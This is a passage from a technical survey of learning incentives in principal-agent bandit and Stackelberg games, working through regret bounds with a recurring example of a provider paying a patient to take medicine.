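For the original patient, with three arms and 10,000 rounds, the search takes 14 rounds per arm, or 42 in all, because 2¹⁴ is the smallest power of two above 10,000.

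| | Arm 1: skip | Arm 2: half | Arm 3: nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum incentive | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Offers accepted, out of 14 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Payment after the search | 0.00016 | 0.30015 | 0.50010 |
| Regret during the search | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The provider loses the most in the search on arm 1, because it pays the patient for something the patient would have done anyway. It loses 4.0 on arm 3 because the patient refuses 13 of the offers and skips the medicine each time. In total, the provider loses 11.6 in learning the three minimum incentives to within about 0.01% of the payoff range.

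### How much of the regret comes from hidden payoffs

Scheid and colleagues bound the regret by adding up three losses:

regret ≤ (1 + *θ*_max − *θ*_min) · *K*⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 2 + (regret of the bandit algorithm)

Here *K* is the number of arms, and *θ*_max and *θ*_min are the principal's highest and lowest average rewards. The first term covers the search, where the principal loses at most a payment of 1 plus *θ*_max − *θ*_min in each round. The second term covers the overpayments after the search, which are at most 2/*T* in each of at most *T* rounds. The third is what the bandit algorithm loses while it learns which arm has the highest reward after payment.

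For the patient, the first term is at most 1.7 × 42, or about 71, and the actual loss is 11.6. The overpayments total about 1.5 if the provider settles on arm 2. The bandit term is usually much larger, with a natural scale of √(*KT*), or about 173 here.

No principal can avoid a loss on that scale in the worst case. Scheid and colleagues point out that even a principal that knew every private payoff would still face an ordinary bandit problem, so the standard lower bounds for bandits apply.

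A numerical example shows where the √(*KT*) bound comes from. Suppose one of three arms is better than the others by 0.017 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. If the principal divides 10,000 rounds equally, it tries each arm about 3,300 times. The standard error of each average is also about 0.017, so the principal cannot reliably tell which arm is best. If it chooses the wrong arms in most rounds, it loses close to 0.017 × 10,000, or about 170, in total reward. This gap is roughly the worst case, because larger gaps are easier to detect and smaller ones lead to smaller losses.

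In this model, hiding the agent's payoffs adds only a term of order *K* log *T* to the principal's regret, which is already of order √(*KT*) in the worst case. Even a perfect view of the agent's payoffs could reduce regret by little more than the search adds. The search adds so little because the agent's choices are exact, whereas the principal's own rewards are noisy.

Relative to √(*KT*), the search takes fewer rounds as *T* grows but more as the number of arms grows. With three arms and a million rounds, the search takes 60 rounds, while √(*KT*) is about 1,730. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, the search takes 1,400 rounds, while √(*KT*) is 1,000.

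It also depends on judging the principal by its worst case. For a fixed problem with clear gaps between the arms, a good bandit algorithm's regret grows only with log *T*, and Scheid and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for any principal that does well on every problem. If the provider's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this lower bound grows as about 27 log *T* for the original patient, while the search bound grows as about 7 log *T* (both natural logarithms). Hidden payoffs are still the smaller part of the problem, but their share no longer vanishes over time.

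These figures describe rates of growth, and the actual guarantees are much weaker. With UCB, the explicit bound in Scheid and colleagues' paper comes to about 4,500 for this patient over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the 3,000 a provider would lose by never paying anything.

### What the result depends on

The cheap search rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's payoffs are the same in every round. If a new patient arrives each week, all the patients must share the same payoffs.
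- The agent is myopic, knows these payoffs and never makes a mistake.
- The principal knows a range that contains the payoffs, and can pay up to the full width of that range.
- The principal can see whether the agent took the arm it paid for. A yes or no is enough for the search.
- The principal's rewards from an arm are independent across rounds, and extreme values are rare.
- The principal knows *T* in advance, because it uses *T* to decide how precisely to search.

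The first assumption matters because IPA pays so little above the minimum. Suppose that just after the search, the patient's payoff from arm 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.299. The provider's offer of 0.30015 is now too small, so the patient skips the medicine. Under IPA, the provider subtracts the payment for the arm it targeted even though the patient refused, so it records about −0.1 for arm 2. It soon gives up on that arm and settles on arm 3 for a net reward of 0.4.

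Because the patient's payoff changed by 0.001, the provider loses about 0.1 a round, or nearly 1,000 over the rest of the game. Adding 0.01 to the payment would have prevented this at a cost of about 100. A principal that doubts the model should probably accept that cost, even though it increases regret under the model.

### When the available arms change

Suppose the provider now has a different set of treatment plans each week, instead of the same three arms, and describes each plan by *d* features, such as the dose and the number of clinic visits. In the linear contextual version of IPA, the agent's payoff and the principal's average reward from a plan are both weighted sums of the plan's features, with different weights for each party. The principal knows neither set of weights, so it has to learn *d* weights for each party, however many plans there are.

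Offering a payment for a single plan no longer gives the provider a clear comparison, because if the patient accepts, the provider does not see which plan the patient would otherwise have chosen. Scheid and colleagues solve this by offering payments for two plans at once. In their units, no two plans differ by more than 2 in the patient's payoff, so offering 3 for one plan and 3 + *π* for another rules out all the rest. If the patient picks the first plan, the provider learns that the patient values it at least *π* more than the second.

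The principal also can't finish searching before it starts to exploit, because the early plans might differ only in dose, and plans with different numbers of clinic visits might appear after a thousand rounds. Contextual IPA checks the current plans each round. It searches if the principal's remaining uncertainty could change any comparison between them by more than about 1/*T*, and otherwise uses the bandit algorithm.

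Choosing the search offers is harder than taking a midpoint because the weights that fit the agent's past choices form a region in *d* dimensions, and a cut can halve the region's volume without narrowing it in the direction that matters for the next set of plans. To handle this, Scheid and colleagues use a method by Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu that sets aside directions in which the region is already thin. They prove that the principal needs at most 192*d* log(*dT*) search rounds, whatever order the plans arrive in.

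The small overpayments now vary from round to round, so the bandit algorithm receives slightly distorted rewards. The distortions add up to at most 4 over the whole game, which a bandit algorithm designed for corrupted data can tolerate. The resulting regret is of order *d*√*T* log *T*. Ordinary linear bandits, with no agent to pay, already have a regret lower bound of order *d*√*T*, so hidden payoffs again make little difference to the rate.

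The constants are large, however. With three features and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows about 5,900 search rounds, more than half the game. The method also uses the exact centre of the region, which is intractable to compute in general, although approximations can preserve the bound.

### Continuous actions

Many incentives set a price on a quantity instead of rewarding one option from a list. For example, a provider might pay a patient in proportion to the share of doses taken, *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the patient's private cost is 2*x*² − *x*. Without payment, the patient takes a quarter of the doses, because this minimizes the cost. If the provider pays 1 per unit of *x*, the patient takes half.

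The patient stops where the cost of taking slightly more equals the payment for it, so the provider can infer the marginal cost at one point from each of these two responses. A choice between arms would have given it only an inequality. The marginal cost is 0 at a quarter and 1 at a half. If the provider knows that the cost is quadratic, it can draw a straight line through these points and conclude that it must pay 2 to get three quarters.

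*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a planner that sets such prices for many agents, none of whom affects the others' costs. The planner wants each agent to reach a target action. It observes incentives and responses but not the costs, which it assumes are polynomials with unknown coefficients. It ignores any response at the end of the permitted range, because a patient who takes every dose might have done so at a lower price.

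The planner must vary its prices enough to separate the coefficients, so it cannot always use its best estimate. Vasileiou and colleagues have the planner track how much information past responses contain. When this amount falls below a rising threshold, the planner draws prices at random from a normal distribution until the amount reaches the threshold again. They prove that such prices provide enough variation even though some of them push agents to the end of the range.

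With the best threshold, the planner's regret over *t* rounds grows no faster than *t*^(2/3) log *t*. This regret is the sum of squared distances between the agents' actions and their targets, and does not include payments.

The result also depends on an unusual assumption about noise. The estimator uses exact data on the agents' responses but noisy data on the incentives, as might happen if a separate statistical agency did the estimation. A planner that used its own exact record of the incentives would need only as many distinct responses as there are coefficients. It could then set the right incentive and stop accumulating regret.

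*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, by the same researchers, allows agents to affect one another. The planner now observes the equilibrium that the agents reach under each set of prices, and the paper assumes conditions that make this equilibrium unique. The planner has to learn how each agent's marginal cost depends on everyone's actions. This requires 10 coefficients per agent with three agents and quadratic marginal costs, and 286 per agent with ten agents and cubic marginal costs. The random prices must therefore move the equilibrium in enough different directions to separate these effects.

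In that framework the bound improves to *t*^(1/2) log *t*, but the regret is now a sum of squared gaps in social cost. It is not comparable with the √(*KT*) of the payment game, where overpaying by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the regret, not the 0.01 that squaring would give. For the setting that gives *t*^(1/2), the bound on the estimation error shrinks only as *t*^(−1/4), so the same argument applied to unsquared gaps would give a bound of order *t*^(3/4). More exploration would lower this to about *t*^(2/3), the same rate as for a principal that balances random offers against its safety margin.

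Squared distance from a target can still be a reasonable measure of loss if the social cost is smooth and lowest at the target, because a small miss then does very little harm. In the payment game, by contrast, an offer slightly below the minimum incentive fails completely.

*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* also covers agents whose costs fluctuate. These fluctuations affect the agents' responses, so ordinary least squares gives biased estimates however much data the planner collects. To remove the bias, the planner issues the same incentive three times in the exploration rounds and combines the different responses, whose errors are independent. The rates stay the same if the fluctuations are bounded and the range of actions is wide enough. Regret is measured here against a fully informed planner that faces the same fluctuations.

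*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared environment that changes over time. Its example is cross-border pollution, where each country's emissions today affect everyone's costs later. At the start of each season, the planner sees the state of the environment and announces taxes and subsidies for every period. At the end of the season, it receives a noisy record of the states and actions. The planner knows how actions change the environment, but not how much each agent cares about the environment or about the cost of acting.

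This planner also explores by adding random amounts to its payments, which it reduces over time. These amounts affect the actions it observes only indirectly, by changing the agents' equilibrium, and the new actions then propagate through the environment. The paper proves that enough variation remains after both steps to identify the agents' preferences. The planner's average regret, this time in unsquared social cost, tends to zero. So does its average net budget, because the planner can design its taxes to pay for its subsidies.

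## Learning incentives when the agent is still learning

A patient who is new to a drug learns a little more about it each week, so the payment that would persuade them to take it keeps changing. The provider cannot see the patient's payoffs from the drug or what the patient believes about them, so it has to infer those beliefs.

### Why the halving search fails

The minimum incentive stays fixed while the provider narrows the range around it if the patient is informed, but it can change if the patient is still learning. Suppose the patient has spent four weeks at half dose, values those weeks at 0.3 on average, and values skipping at 0.6. The minimum incentive for arm 2 is then 0.3. If a fifth week at half dose is worth 0 to the patient, the average falls to 0.24 and the minimum incentive rises to 0.36. A provider that had already narrowed the range to between 0.297 and 0.305 would have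 ruled out the new value.

The search itself causes some of this movement, because the patient gets another week's experience of arm 2 when they accept an offer, and of whatever they chose instead when they refuse.

A learning agent may also explore an arm regardless of what the principal offers, and the principal would mistake this for a refusal. Past payments also distort the agent's responses. A no-regret agent only has to do about as well as its best fixed arm over the whole run, so one that is already well ahead of that benchmark can ignore the current offer for a long time.

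Researchers have to assume something about how the agent learns. Their assumptions and benchmarks differ, so a smaller exponent in a regret bound does not always mean a better algorithm.

### Agents whose mistakes become rarer

*When the Agent Learns Too*, by the three researchers who devised the polytope estimator, leaves the agent's learning method open. It assumes only that in round *t* the agent picks the wrong arm, judged by its true payoffs and the incentives on offer, with probability at most

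*k* √(log 2*t* / *t*)

for some constant *k* of at least 1. With *k* = 1, this allows about 560 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. With *k* = 10, the limit stays above 1 for the first 728 rounds, so it does not constrain a patient who receives weekly offers for the first fourteen years.

A single mistake can leave the original polytope empty, so the new estimator does not require every choice to fit. It picks the candidate list of payoffs under which the agent would have given up the least in total over past rounds.

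Suppose the patient forgets the pills in a week when the provider offers 0.5 for arm 2, and later accepts 0.35 twice. No minimum incentive fits all three choices. If the minimum were 0.5, the patient would have lost 0.15 in each of the two weeks they accepted, or 0.3 in total. If it were 0.35, they would have lost 0.15 once, by refusing 0.5. The estimate is therefore 0.35, which gives the smaller total loss.

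The principal has to explore more often than the agent errs, so that informative offers outweigh the agent's mistakes. Under the policy, the principal makes random offers with a probability that falls only slightly faster than *t*^(−1/4), compared with 1/*t* when the agent is informed. With the multiplier set to one in both cases, the principal makes about 1,300 random offers in 10,000 rounds instead of about 10.

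In the remaining rounds the principal adds a safety margin to its estimate, and these margins account for most of the regret bound. The bound is of order *T*^(11/12) √(log *T*), with an exponent that can be made as close to 11/12 as desired. Regret is measured against a principal that knows every average payoff and faces an agent that knows its own, so it includes the loss caused by the agent's ignorance.

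The bound implies that the average loss tends to zero, but it is too weak to be a practical guarantee. The margin shrinks by only about 7% between round 100 and round 10,000. Even with every constant set to one, *T*^(11/12) √(log *T*) exceeds *T* until *T* reaches about 24 million rounds.

### Bargaining with a learner

Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) obtain a better rate in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* by assuming more about the agent. They start from the Coase theorem, under which people who affect one another can reach the outcome with the greatest joint value by making payments, whoever holds the property rights, as long as those rights are clear and bargaining costs are low.

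Their example is an upstream firm whose pollution harms a downstream firm. Suppose the upstream firm sells *q* units at a price of 1 each and a total cost of *q*²/2, and each unit does 0.4 of damage to the downstream firm. Left alone, the upstream firm makes 1 unit and earns 0.5. If it made 0.6 units, it would earn 0.42, and the damage would fall from 0.4 to 0.24. The downstream firm can pay 0.08 to cover the upstream firm's lost profit and still gain 0.08.

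Textbook versions of the theorem assume that both firms know these numbers, but in practice they may not. The paper cites a 2012 study by Abildtrup and colleagues of a Danish case in which waterworks could pay farmers to pollute less. Bargaining fell short of the efficient outcome, partly because the two sides had different information.

In the paper's model, both firms learn from noisy results. Without transfers, an upstream firm that learns well settles on the action that is best for itself. If that action is not part of the joint optimum, the loss in total welfare grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*. In the example, the loss would reach 800 after 10,000 rounds. With transfers, the downstream firm becomes a principal that pays for one upstream action at a time, and the paper gives a policy for this firm that makes the average welfare loss tend to zero.

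The policy makes the strong assumption that the agent's regret stays low during every stretch of rounds in which the offer does not change. The principal can then repeat an offer many times and see how the agent mostly responds, because good choices in earlier rounds cannot offset bad ones under the current offer. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, Liu and Ratliff report that if the agent's regret grows like the square root of the length of the stretch, the principal's regret is of order *T*^(3/4), ignoring logarithms.

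A rough calculation shows how such an exponent can arise. Suppose the principal pays the minimum incentive plus a margin *δ*. The agent gives up *δ* each time it refuses, so an agent with regret √*T* can refuse up to √*T*/*δ* times. If the principal loses about 1 from each refusal, it loses *δT* from overpaying and up to √*T*/*δ* from refusals. The sum of these two terms is smallest when *δ* is *T*^(−1/4), which makes each term *T*^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, the margin is 0.1, and the principal loses 1,000 from overpaying and faces up to 1,000 refusals. A margin of 2/*T* was enough in the previous section because an informed agent never refuses an offer above the minimum.

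Liu and Ratliff object that the assumption excludes many ordinary agents. To keep its regret low in every stretch of time, an agent must retest arms that did badly. A patient who tries the full dose once, has a terrible week and never takes it again is not retesting, and may keep incurring regret as long as the offer stays the same.

### Agents that follow their own averages

The agent in Liu and Ratliff's basic model is simpler. It keeps an average of the rewards it has received from each arm and picks the arm whose average plus incentive is highest. It experiments only if the principal pays it to.

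In each round, they compare the principal with a benchmark principal that knows the agent's current averages and makes the best offer. When the bad week raises the minimum incentive for arm 2 from 0.3 to 0.36, the benchmark falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and a provider that pays 0.36 has no regret for that round. This seems fair to a provider that cannot control the patient's luck. But the benchmark takes the averages as given, so it does not count what the principal loses by failing to teach the agent. A provider might do better over the years by paying for a few extra weeks at half dose to correct an unlucky first impression.

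The algorithm divides the arms into good and bad according to their joint totals, the principal's reward plus the agent's payoff. It works in phases, each roughly four times as long as the one before. In each phase, the principal does the following:

1. It pays the agent to play every bad arm a moderate number of times.
2. It searches for the minimum incentive of each good arm.
3. It adds a margin to cover later movements in the agent's averages, and pays for each good arm an equal number of times.
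4. It tests each good arm against the others and moves the losers to the bad list.

Step 2 uses a halving search with one extra check. After every refusal, the principal repeats the last payment that the agent accepted. If the agent refuses that too, its averages have moved out of the range and the search stops. The search takes at most 28 rounds per arm when *T* is 10,000, twice as many as for an informed agent.

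In step 4, the principal has to compare joint totals, although it knows only its own part of each. It therefore offers, for each good arm, 1 plus its own average reward from that arm. With accurate averages, the provider would offer the patient 1.2, 1.8 and 1.9 for the three arms. Adding their own average rewards would give the patient totals of 1.8, 2.1 and 2.0, so they would pick arm 2, which has the highest joint total.

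The principal adds a bonus to the arm it is testing to avoid dropping it too early, and halves this bonus in each phase. Arm 3 reaches 2.2 with a bonus of 0.2 and is kept, but with a bonus of 0.05 it reaches only 2.05 and goes onto the bad list. The payments in these tests are far above the minimum, but the principal makes only one such offer per good arm in each phase.

### Why the principal keeps paying for bad arms

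Unlike an ordinary elimination algorithm, the algorithm here has to be able to return to arms on the bad list, because a bad arm can still determine how large an incentive a good arm needs. Skipping has the lowest joint total, 0.8, so it soon goes on the bad list. But it is also the patient's favourite, so the provider has to measure every minimum incentive against it.

If the patient has skipped only ten times, one more skipped week worth 0 lowers the average for skipping from 0.6 to about 0.55, which makes every other arm about 0.05 cheaper to induce. After 1,000 skipped weeks, the same week would lower the average by less than 0.001. The provider cannot assume that skipping has stopped, because each refusal during a search may produce another skipped week.

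The principal therefore pays for bad arms often enough to steady the agent's averages without spending too much. For example, if arm 2 is the only good arm left and the principal paid for it 10,000 times in the last phase, it then pays for each of the two bad arms about 71 times.

The resulting regret is of order √(*KT* log(*KT*)), within a logarithmic factor of the √(*KT*) that no principal can avoid. By this benchmark, the principal's regret is hardly higher with an agent that learns by simple averaging than with an informed one. On problems with clear gaps between the arms, however, a principal that keeps playing bad arms cannot match the log *T* regret possible with an informed agent. Liu and Ratliff leave open whether another algorithm could match it.

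They also let the agent ignore the offer and explore, with a probability that falls as fast as the error rate in *When the Agent Learns Too*. The principal now runs each search about 26 times when *T* is 10,000, so that the agent very probably doesn't explore during at least one of them. It cannot tell which one, so it tries the resulting payments from the lowest up and drops any that the agent refuses more often than exploration could explain. It also repeats the elimination tests and takes the majority result. It needs larger margins and more rounds on bad arms, which raises the regret to order *T*^(2/3).

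The last column of the table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Agent | Benchmark | Bound | At a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at a falling rate (*When the Agent Learns Too*) | Best offer to an informed agent | *T*^(11/12) | 316,000 |
| Has low regret whenever offers stay constant (*Learning to Mitigate Externalities*) | Best offer to an informed agent | *T*^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Follows its averages and sometimes explores (Liu and Ratliff) | Best offer given its current averages | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
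| Follows its averages (Liu and Ratliff) | Best offer given its current averages | √*T* | 1,000 |

The 11/12 in the first row reflects the method more than the difficulty of the problem. Liu and Ratliff read the model in that row as one where the agent picks the truly best arm whenever it is not exploring. Under that reading, a version of their algorithm reduces the regret to order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors.

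### Paying the agent until it is indifferent

Zhang and colleagues assume much less. Their agent may use any method whose regret stays below *C*√*T* for some constant *C*. The agent chooses before it sees the current payments, so it can respond only to what it has received in the past.

Their method of lowering the payment on whichever arm the agent plays and raising the others comes from a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The principal chooses payments between 0 and 2 that average 1 across the arms. It tries to minimize the agent's total, meaning payoff plus payment, while the agent tries to maximize it. The principal does best by exactly offsetting the differences between the agent's payoffs. For the original patient, this means paying 0.73 for skipping, 1.03 for half the medicine and 1.23 for nearly all of it, which makes every arm worth 1.33. Any other payments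 with the same average would leave some arm worth more than 1.33, and the patient could gain by playing it.

When both sides of a zero-sum game use no-regret methods, their average play approaches this solution. The average payments therefore converge to the negative of the agent's payoffs, plus a constant. With three arms and 10,000 rounds, each choice lowers the payment on the chosen arm by about 0.012 and raises the payments on the other two by about 0.006 each. The principal only needs to see the agent's choices to make these changes.

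The method also prevents the agent from building up the credit that ruins the halving search. The principal's no-regret rule keeps the patient's average total from rising much above 1.33. Since the payments always average 1, at least one fixed arm would have earned 1.33 or more, so the patient can never earn much more than the best fixed arm would have.

To learn *m* payoffs to within *ε*, the principal needs on the order of

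(*m*³ + *C*²*m*²) / *ε*²

rounds. With three arms, *C* = 1 and a precision of 0.01, this comes to 360,000 before the constant factor, whereas the halving search needs 14 rounds with an informed patient. At one offer a week, 360,000 rounds would take nearly 7,000 years. The method makes sense only for software agents, such as the automated bidders described by Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, which may take part in millions of auctions an hour.

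A better method could need fewer rounds, but most of the dependence on *ε* would remain. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least *C*²/(4*ε*²) rounds, or 2,500 in this example, because an agent allowed that much regret can ignore small differences in payoff. They also show that the minimum total payment needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

With several agents, the principal studies one at a time. It sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays them 2 for taking it. This is more than any payoff difference, so they almost always comply. The number of rounds grows as a power of the number of possible action combinations.

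### Giving each test a fresh start

Signals can also make the halving search work when the agent is still learning. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, attach a new signal to every payment test and assume that the agent learns separately under each signal, so the agent starts every test with no history.

At each stage, the principal tests two payments, one just below the middle of the remaining range and one just above. It counts a test only if the agent plays the paid arm in at least three quarters of the rounds or at most one quarter. It needs two payments because one may be so close to the minimum incentive that the agent never settles. With *C* = 1, the principal would first test the patient on 0.25 and 0.75, for 256 rounds each. The patient would accept 0.75 most of the time. The test of 0.25 might be inconclusive, because 0.25 is only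 0.05 below the minimum incentive, but the range would still shrink from 1 to 0.83.

Narrower ranges need longer tests, so the last few stages account for most of the total test length, which is of order *mC*²/*ε*². The total grows in proportion to the number of arms rather than to its cube. Zhang and colleagues had considered such a search and expected it to add a factor of log(1/*ε*), which Yorulmaz and Başar avoid by keeping the early tests short.

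The assumption about labels is reasonable for software that keeps a separate memory for each context, but less reasonable for people. A patient, for example, is unlikely to forget last month's payments because the provider renamed the programme.

### Steering the agent

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the principal spends the first part of the game estimating the payoffs, then uses the estimates to steer play. It computes the best combination of recommendations and payments for the estimated game and offers that combination for the rest of the game. For a single patient, the optimum is again a payment of 0.3 for arm 2.

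The principal has to add a little to each payment, both to cover its estimation error and to give an agent that tolerates some regret a stronger reason to obey. This is the same trade-off as in the bargaining problem. Over *T* rounds, the principal's average reward is within order *T*^(−1/4) of the optimum, so its total loss is of order *T*^(3/4). After a million rounds, *T*^(−1/4) is about 0.03.

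Zhang and colleagues also prove that against some no-regret agents, even a fully informed principal can do no better than the same optimum, up to a term that vanishes as *T* grows. With such agents, a principal that starts without knowing the payoffs needs more time but loses nothing in the long-run average.

Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning and steering in games with several moves, where the principal sees only the outcome of each play. The average gap is also of order *T*^(−1/4), up to logarithms, and the average payments shrink towards zero at the slower rate of *T*^(−1/8). The payments can shrink because the principal steers towards an equilibrium, in which each agent wants to follow its recommendation as long as the others do. This would not work with the single patient, who would go back to skipping as soon as the payments stopped.

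### Influence without payments

A principal that cannot pay has to influence the agent through its own moves. The usual target is the Stackelberg value, the most the principal can earn on average by committing to one strategy and letting the agent play its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that, under mild conditions, a principal that knows the agent's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner.

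A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has no such guarantee. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the leader uses, there is a no-regret learner that makes the leader fall short of the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to *T* in one of the two games, even though the leader knows that only two lists of payoffs are possible.

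A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can make up for this by knowing more about how the learner learns. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give two examples. In one, the learner has only two actions and always shifts towards the better one. In the other, the leader knows the learner's update rule, including its step sizes. In both cases, the leader can estimate the payoffs in a vanishing share of the rounds and then commit to a strategy that is safe against small errors in the estimate.

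*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions. It assumes that the learner's regret is low at every point in the game, and that each of the learner's possible best responses is optimal against more than a tiny share of the leader's strategies. A leader can then find a nearly optimal commitment against any such learner, but this may take exponentially many rounds.

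They prove that this delay is sometimes unavoidable. Their hard case uses a mean-based learner, which nearly always plays an action whose total reward over the past is close to the highest. To see how the learner responds to a new strategy, the leader has to play that strategy until it dominates the history. A small majority of the history is not enough, because the learner also has safe actions that do fairly well against a mixed history. Each observation therefore multiplies the length of the history. If every observation doubled it, 20 observations would make it about a million times longer.

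Learners that forget old rounds are easier for the leader to learn about. Online gradient descent, for example, keeps its regret low over every stretch of rounds, so the leader needs only a polynomial number of rounds. A polynomial number is also enough in the hard games if the learner has no swap regret, meaning it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

A leader that changes its strategy over time can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal sequence of moves against a mean-based learner, even given all the payoffs and the learning rule. Zhang and colleagues' paying principal avoids this planning problem because it seeks only the value it can secure against every no-regret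 agent, not the most it could extract from a particular one.

### What payments change

A leader's move changes the value of all the learner's actions by amounts the leader does not know, and the leader may have no move that makes the learner reveal the comparison the leader needs. A principal's payment, by contrast, raises the value of one chosen arm by a known amount. The principal can therefore set up any comparison it wants, and can adjust the payments until the agent is indifferent between all its arms.

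Payments also change what a learning agent ends up doing. Kolumbus and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma between two no-regret agents. Without payments, both agents learn to defect and get 1/3 each. If the second agent cooperates while the first defects, the first gets 2 and the second gets nothing. The first player can have its agent pay slightly more than 1/3 whenever the second agent cooperates. The second agent then learns to cooperate, and the first player's payoff rises from 1/3 to almost 5/3. Kolumbus and colleagues assume that the players know the second agent's minimum incentive, 1/3, whereas a principal in the earlier models would have to discover it.

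The gains can come at someone else's expense. The same paper finds that in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders whose agents pay one another can collude fully and leave the seller with almost no revenue.

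## How learning speed changes with outcome, action, type and payoff feedback

A provider needs only a few dozen rounds to find its minimum incentives when the same informed patient returns every week. But many principals face a different agent each time, or see only the result of the agent's work. How much this slows learning depends on what the principal observes and what it already knew about the agents. Most theorems on this question assume that agents are myopic and know their own payoffs.

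### Changing followers seen only through their actions

Bollini and colleagues study a leader that cannot pay its follower. The leader commits to playing each of its few actions with a certain probability, and a follower of a random type then plays its best response. The leader doesn't know the types' payoffs or how common each type is. Under action feedback, it sees only the follower's action.

They prove that under any learning algorithm, the leader's regret in some of these games grows exponentially in *L*, the number of bits needed to write down a follower's payoff, even when there are few actions and few types. In the games used in the proof, the good commitments lie in a tiny region, and a failed attempt gives no clue to where that region is.

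The leader in the proof has three actions, so its possible commitments form a triangle with one action at each corner. Bollini and colleagues cut this triangle into many small triangles of equal size and make one of them the hidden region. The follower has one special action, which gives the leader a payoff of 1, and three ordinary actions, which give the leader 0. There are three types of follower, all equally common.

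1. Inside the hidden region, all three types play the special action.
2. Outside it, each type plays an ordinary action, and no two types play the same one.
3. A leader outside the region therefore sees each ordinary action with probability one third, wherever its commitment lies.

The leader learns from a miss only that this commitment was wrong. Up to six small triangles meet at a point, so the leader can rule out at most six per round. Dividing each side of the large triangle into 1,024 parts gives 1,048,576 small triangles. After about 43,700 rounds, the leader has checked at most a quarter of them, so in a typical game of this kind it has a 75% chance of having earned nothing.

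Bollini and colleagues put the regret at order 2^(2*L*), which would be about 2⁶⁴ for 32-bit payoffs, but their proof supports a weaker figure. Describing triangles with sides of 2^(−*B*) takes payoffs of up to *C*′*B* bits, for some constant *C*′, so *L* bits are enough for about 2^(2*L*/*C*′) triangles. This still grows exponentially with *L*, but it reaches 2⁶⁴ at 32 bits only if *C*′ is 1.

The theorem still allows the leader to stop losing eventually in any one game. It could check every small triangle, find the hidden region and stay there. But no algorithm can guarantee low average regret by a fixed date in all such games, because a game with finer payoffs can always have a smaller hidden region.

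### Why one fixed follower is easier

If only one of the three types ever appeared, the leader could learn from the ordinary actions which way to move. The hidden region has three sides, and each ordinary action corresponds to one of them. When the leader's commitment misses the region, a follower of the first type plays the action for the side that the commitment is furthest beyond. The leader can then close in on the region much as the provider closes in on a minimum incentive. With a single type and fixed numbers of actions, the number of queries the best known method needs grows only in proportion to *L*.

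The three types use the same three actions as directions, but each assigns them to the sides differently, so a leader that doesn't know which type it faced can't interpret the action. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the types are equally common and the three actions have the same frequencies everywhere outside the region. The proof needs this balance because if one type were more common, the frequencies would differ from place to place and give the leader some guidance.

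### What a type label adds

Under type feedback, the leader also learns which type it faced, so it can interpret the action. It doesn't learn that type's payoffs, so it still has to study each type separately.

Bollini and colleagues' algorithm does this in phases, with a tolerance *ε* that halves from one phase to the next:

1. The leader repeats one commitment for about 1/*ε*² rounds and counts how often each type appears. It ignores types that are rarer than roughly *ε*.
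2. For each common type it hasn't yet studied, it learns which commitments lead to which action. To test a commitment on a type, it repeats the commitment until that type turns up, which takes up to about 1/*ε* rounds.
3. It drops all commitments that now look worse than the best one by more than a multiple of *ε*.

A phase lasts about 1/*ε*² rounds, and the leader loses a multiple of *ε* in each, so the phase adds about 1/*ε* to the regret. By round *T*, the tolerance *ε* has fallen to about 1/√*T*. The last phase adds the most, and the total regret is of order √*T*, ignoring logarithms. The bound also grows with the square of the number of types and exponentially with the number of the leader's own actions. The exponential growth is unavoidable even with a single follower type.

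*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* gives a lower bound of order √*T* even for a leader that knows every type's payoffs, so once the leader has labels, not knowing the payoffs doesn't change the exponent of *T*.

Prior knowledge matters much more when the leader does not see the follower's type. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) assumes that the leader knows the payoffs of every possible type. With random types, its algorithms have regret of order √*T* when the leader sees the type after each round and *T*^(2/3) when it sees only the action. After a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The 10,000 is only an upper bound, so the true difference may be smaller.

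A leader with this knowledge could calculate the location of the hidden region before the first round. It would only have to learn how common the types are, which it can estimate from actions alone. Even labels and known payoffs aren't always enough, however. In the model of Harris and colleagues, both sides also see some outside information, such as a flight's destination in airport security. They prove that if an adversary chooses both this information and the follower types, regret can grow in proportion to *T*.

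### Changing patients and a single payment

Payments prevent the worst of these problems. Suppose a new patient arrives each week and the provider offers money for one arm. Each patient accepts if the offer covers their minimum incentive, so a higher offer never lowers the share who accept. A provider that pays slightly more than the best amount therefore loses very little, so the good offers can't all lie in a tiny region.

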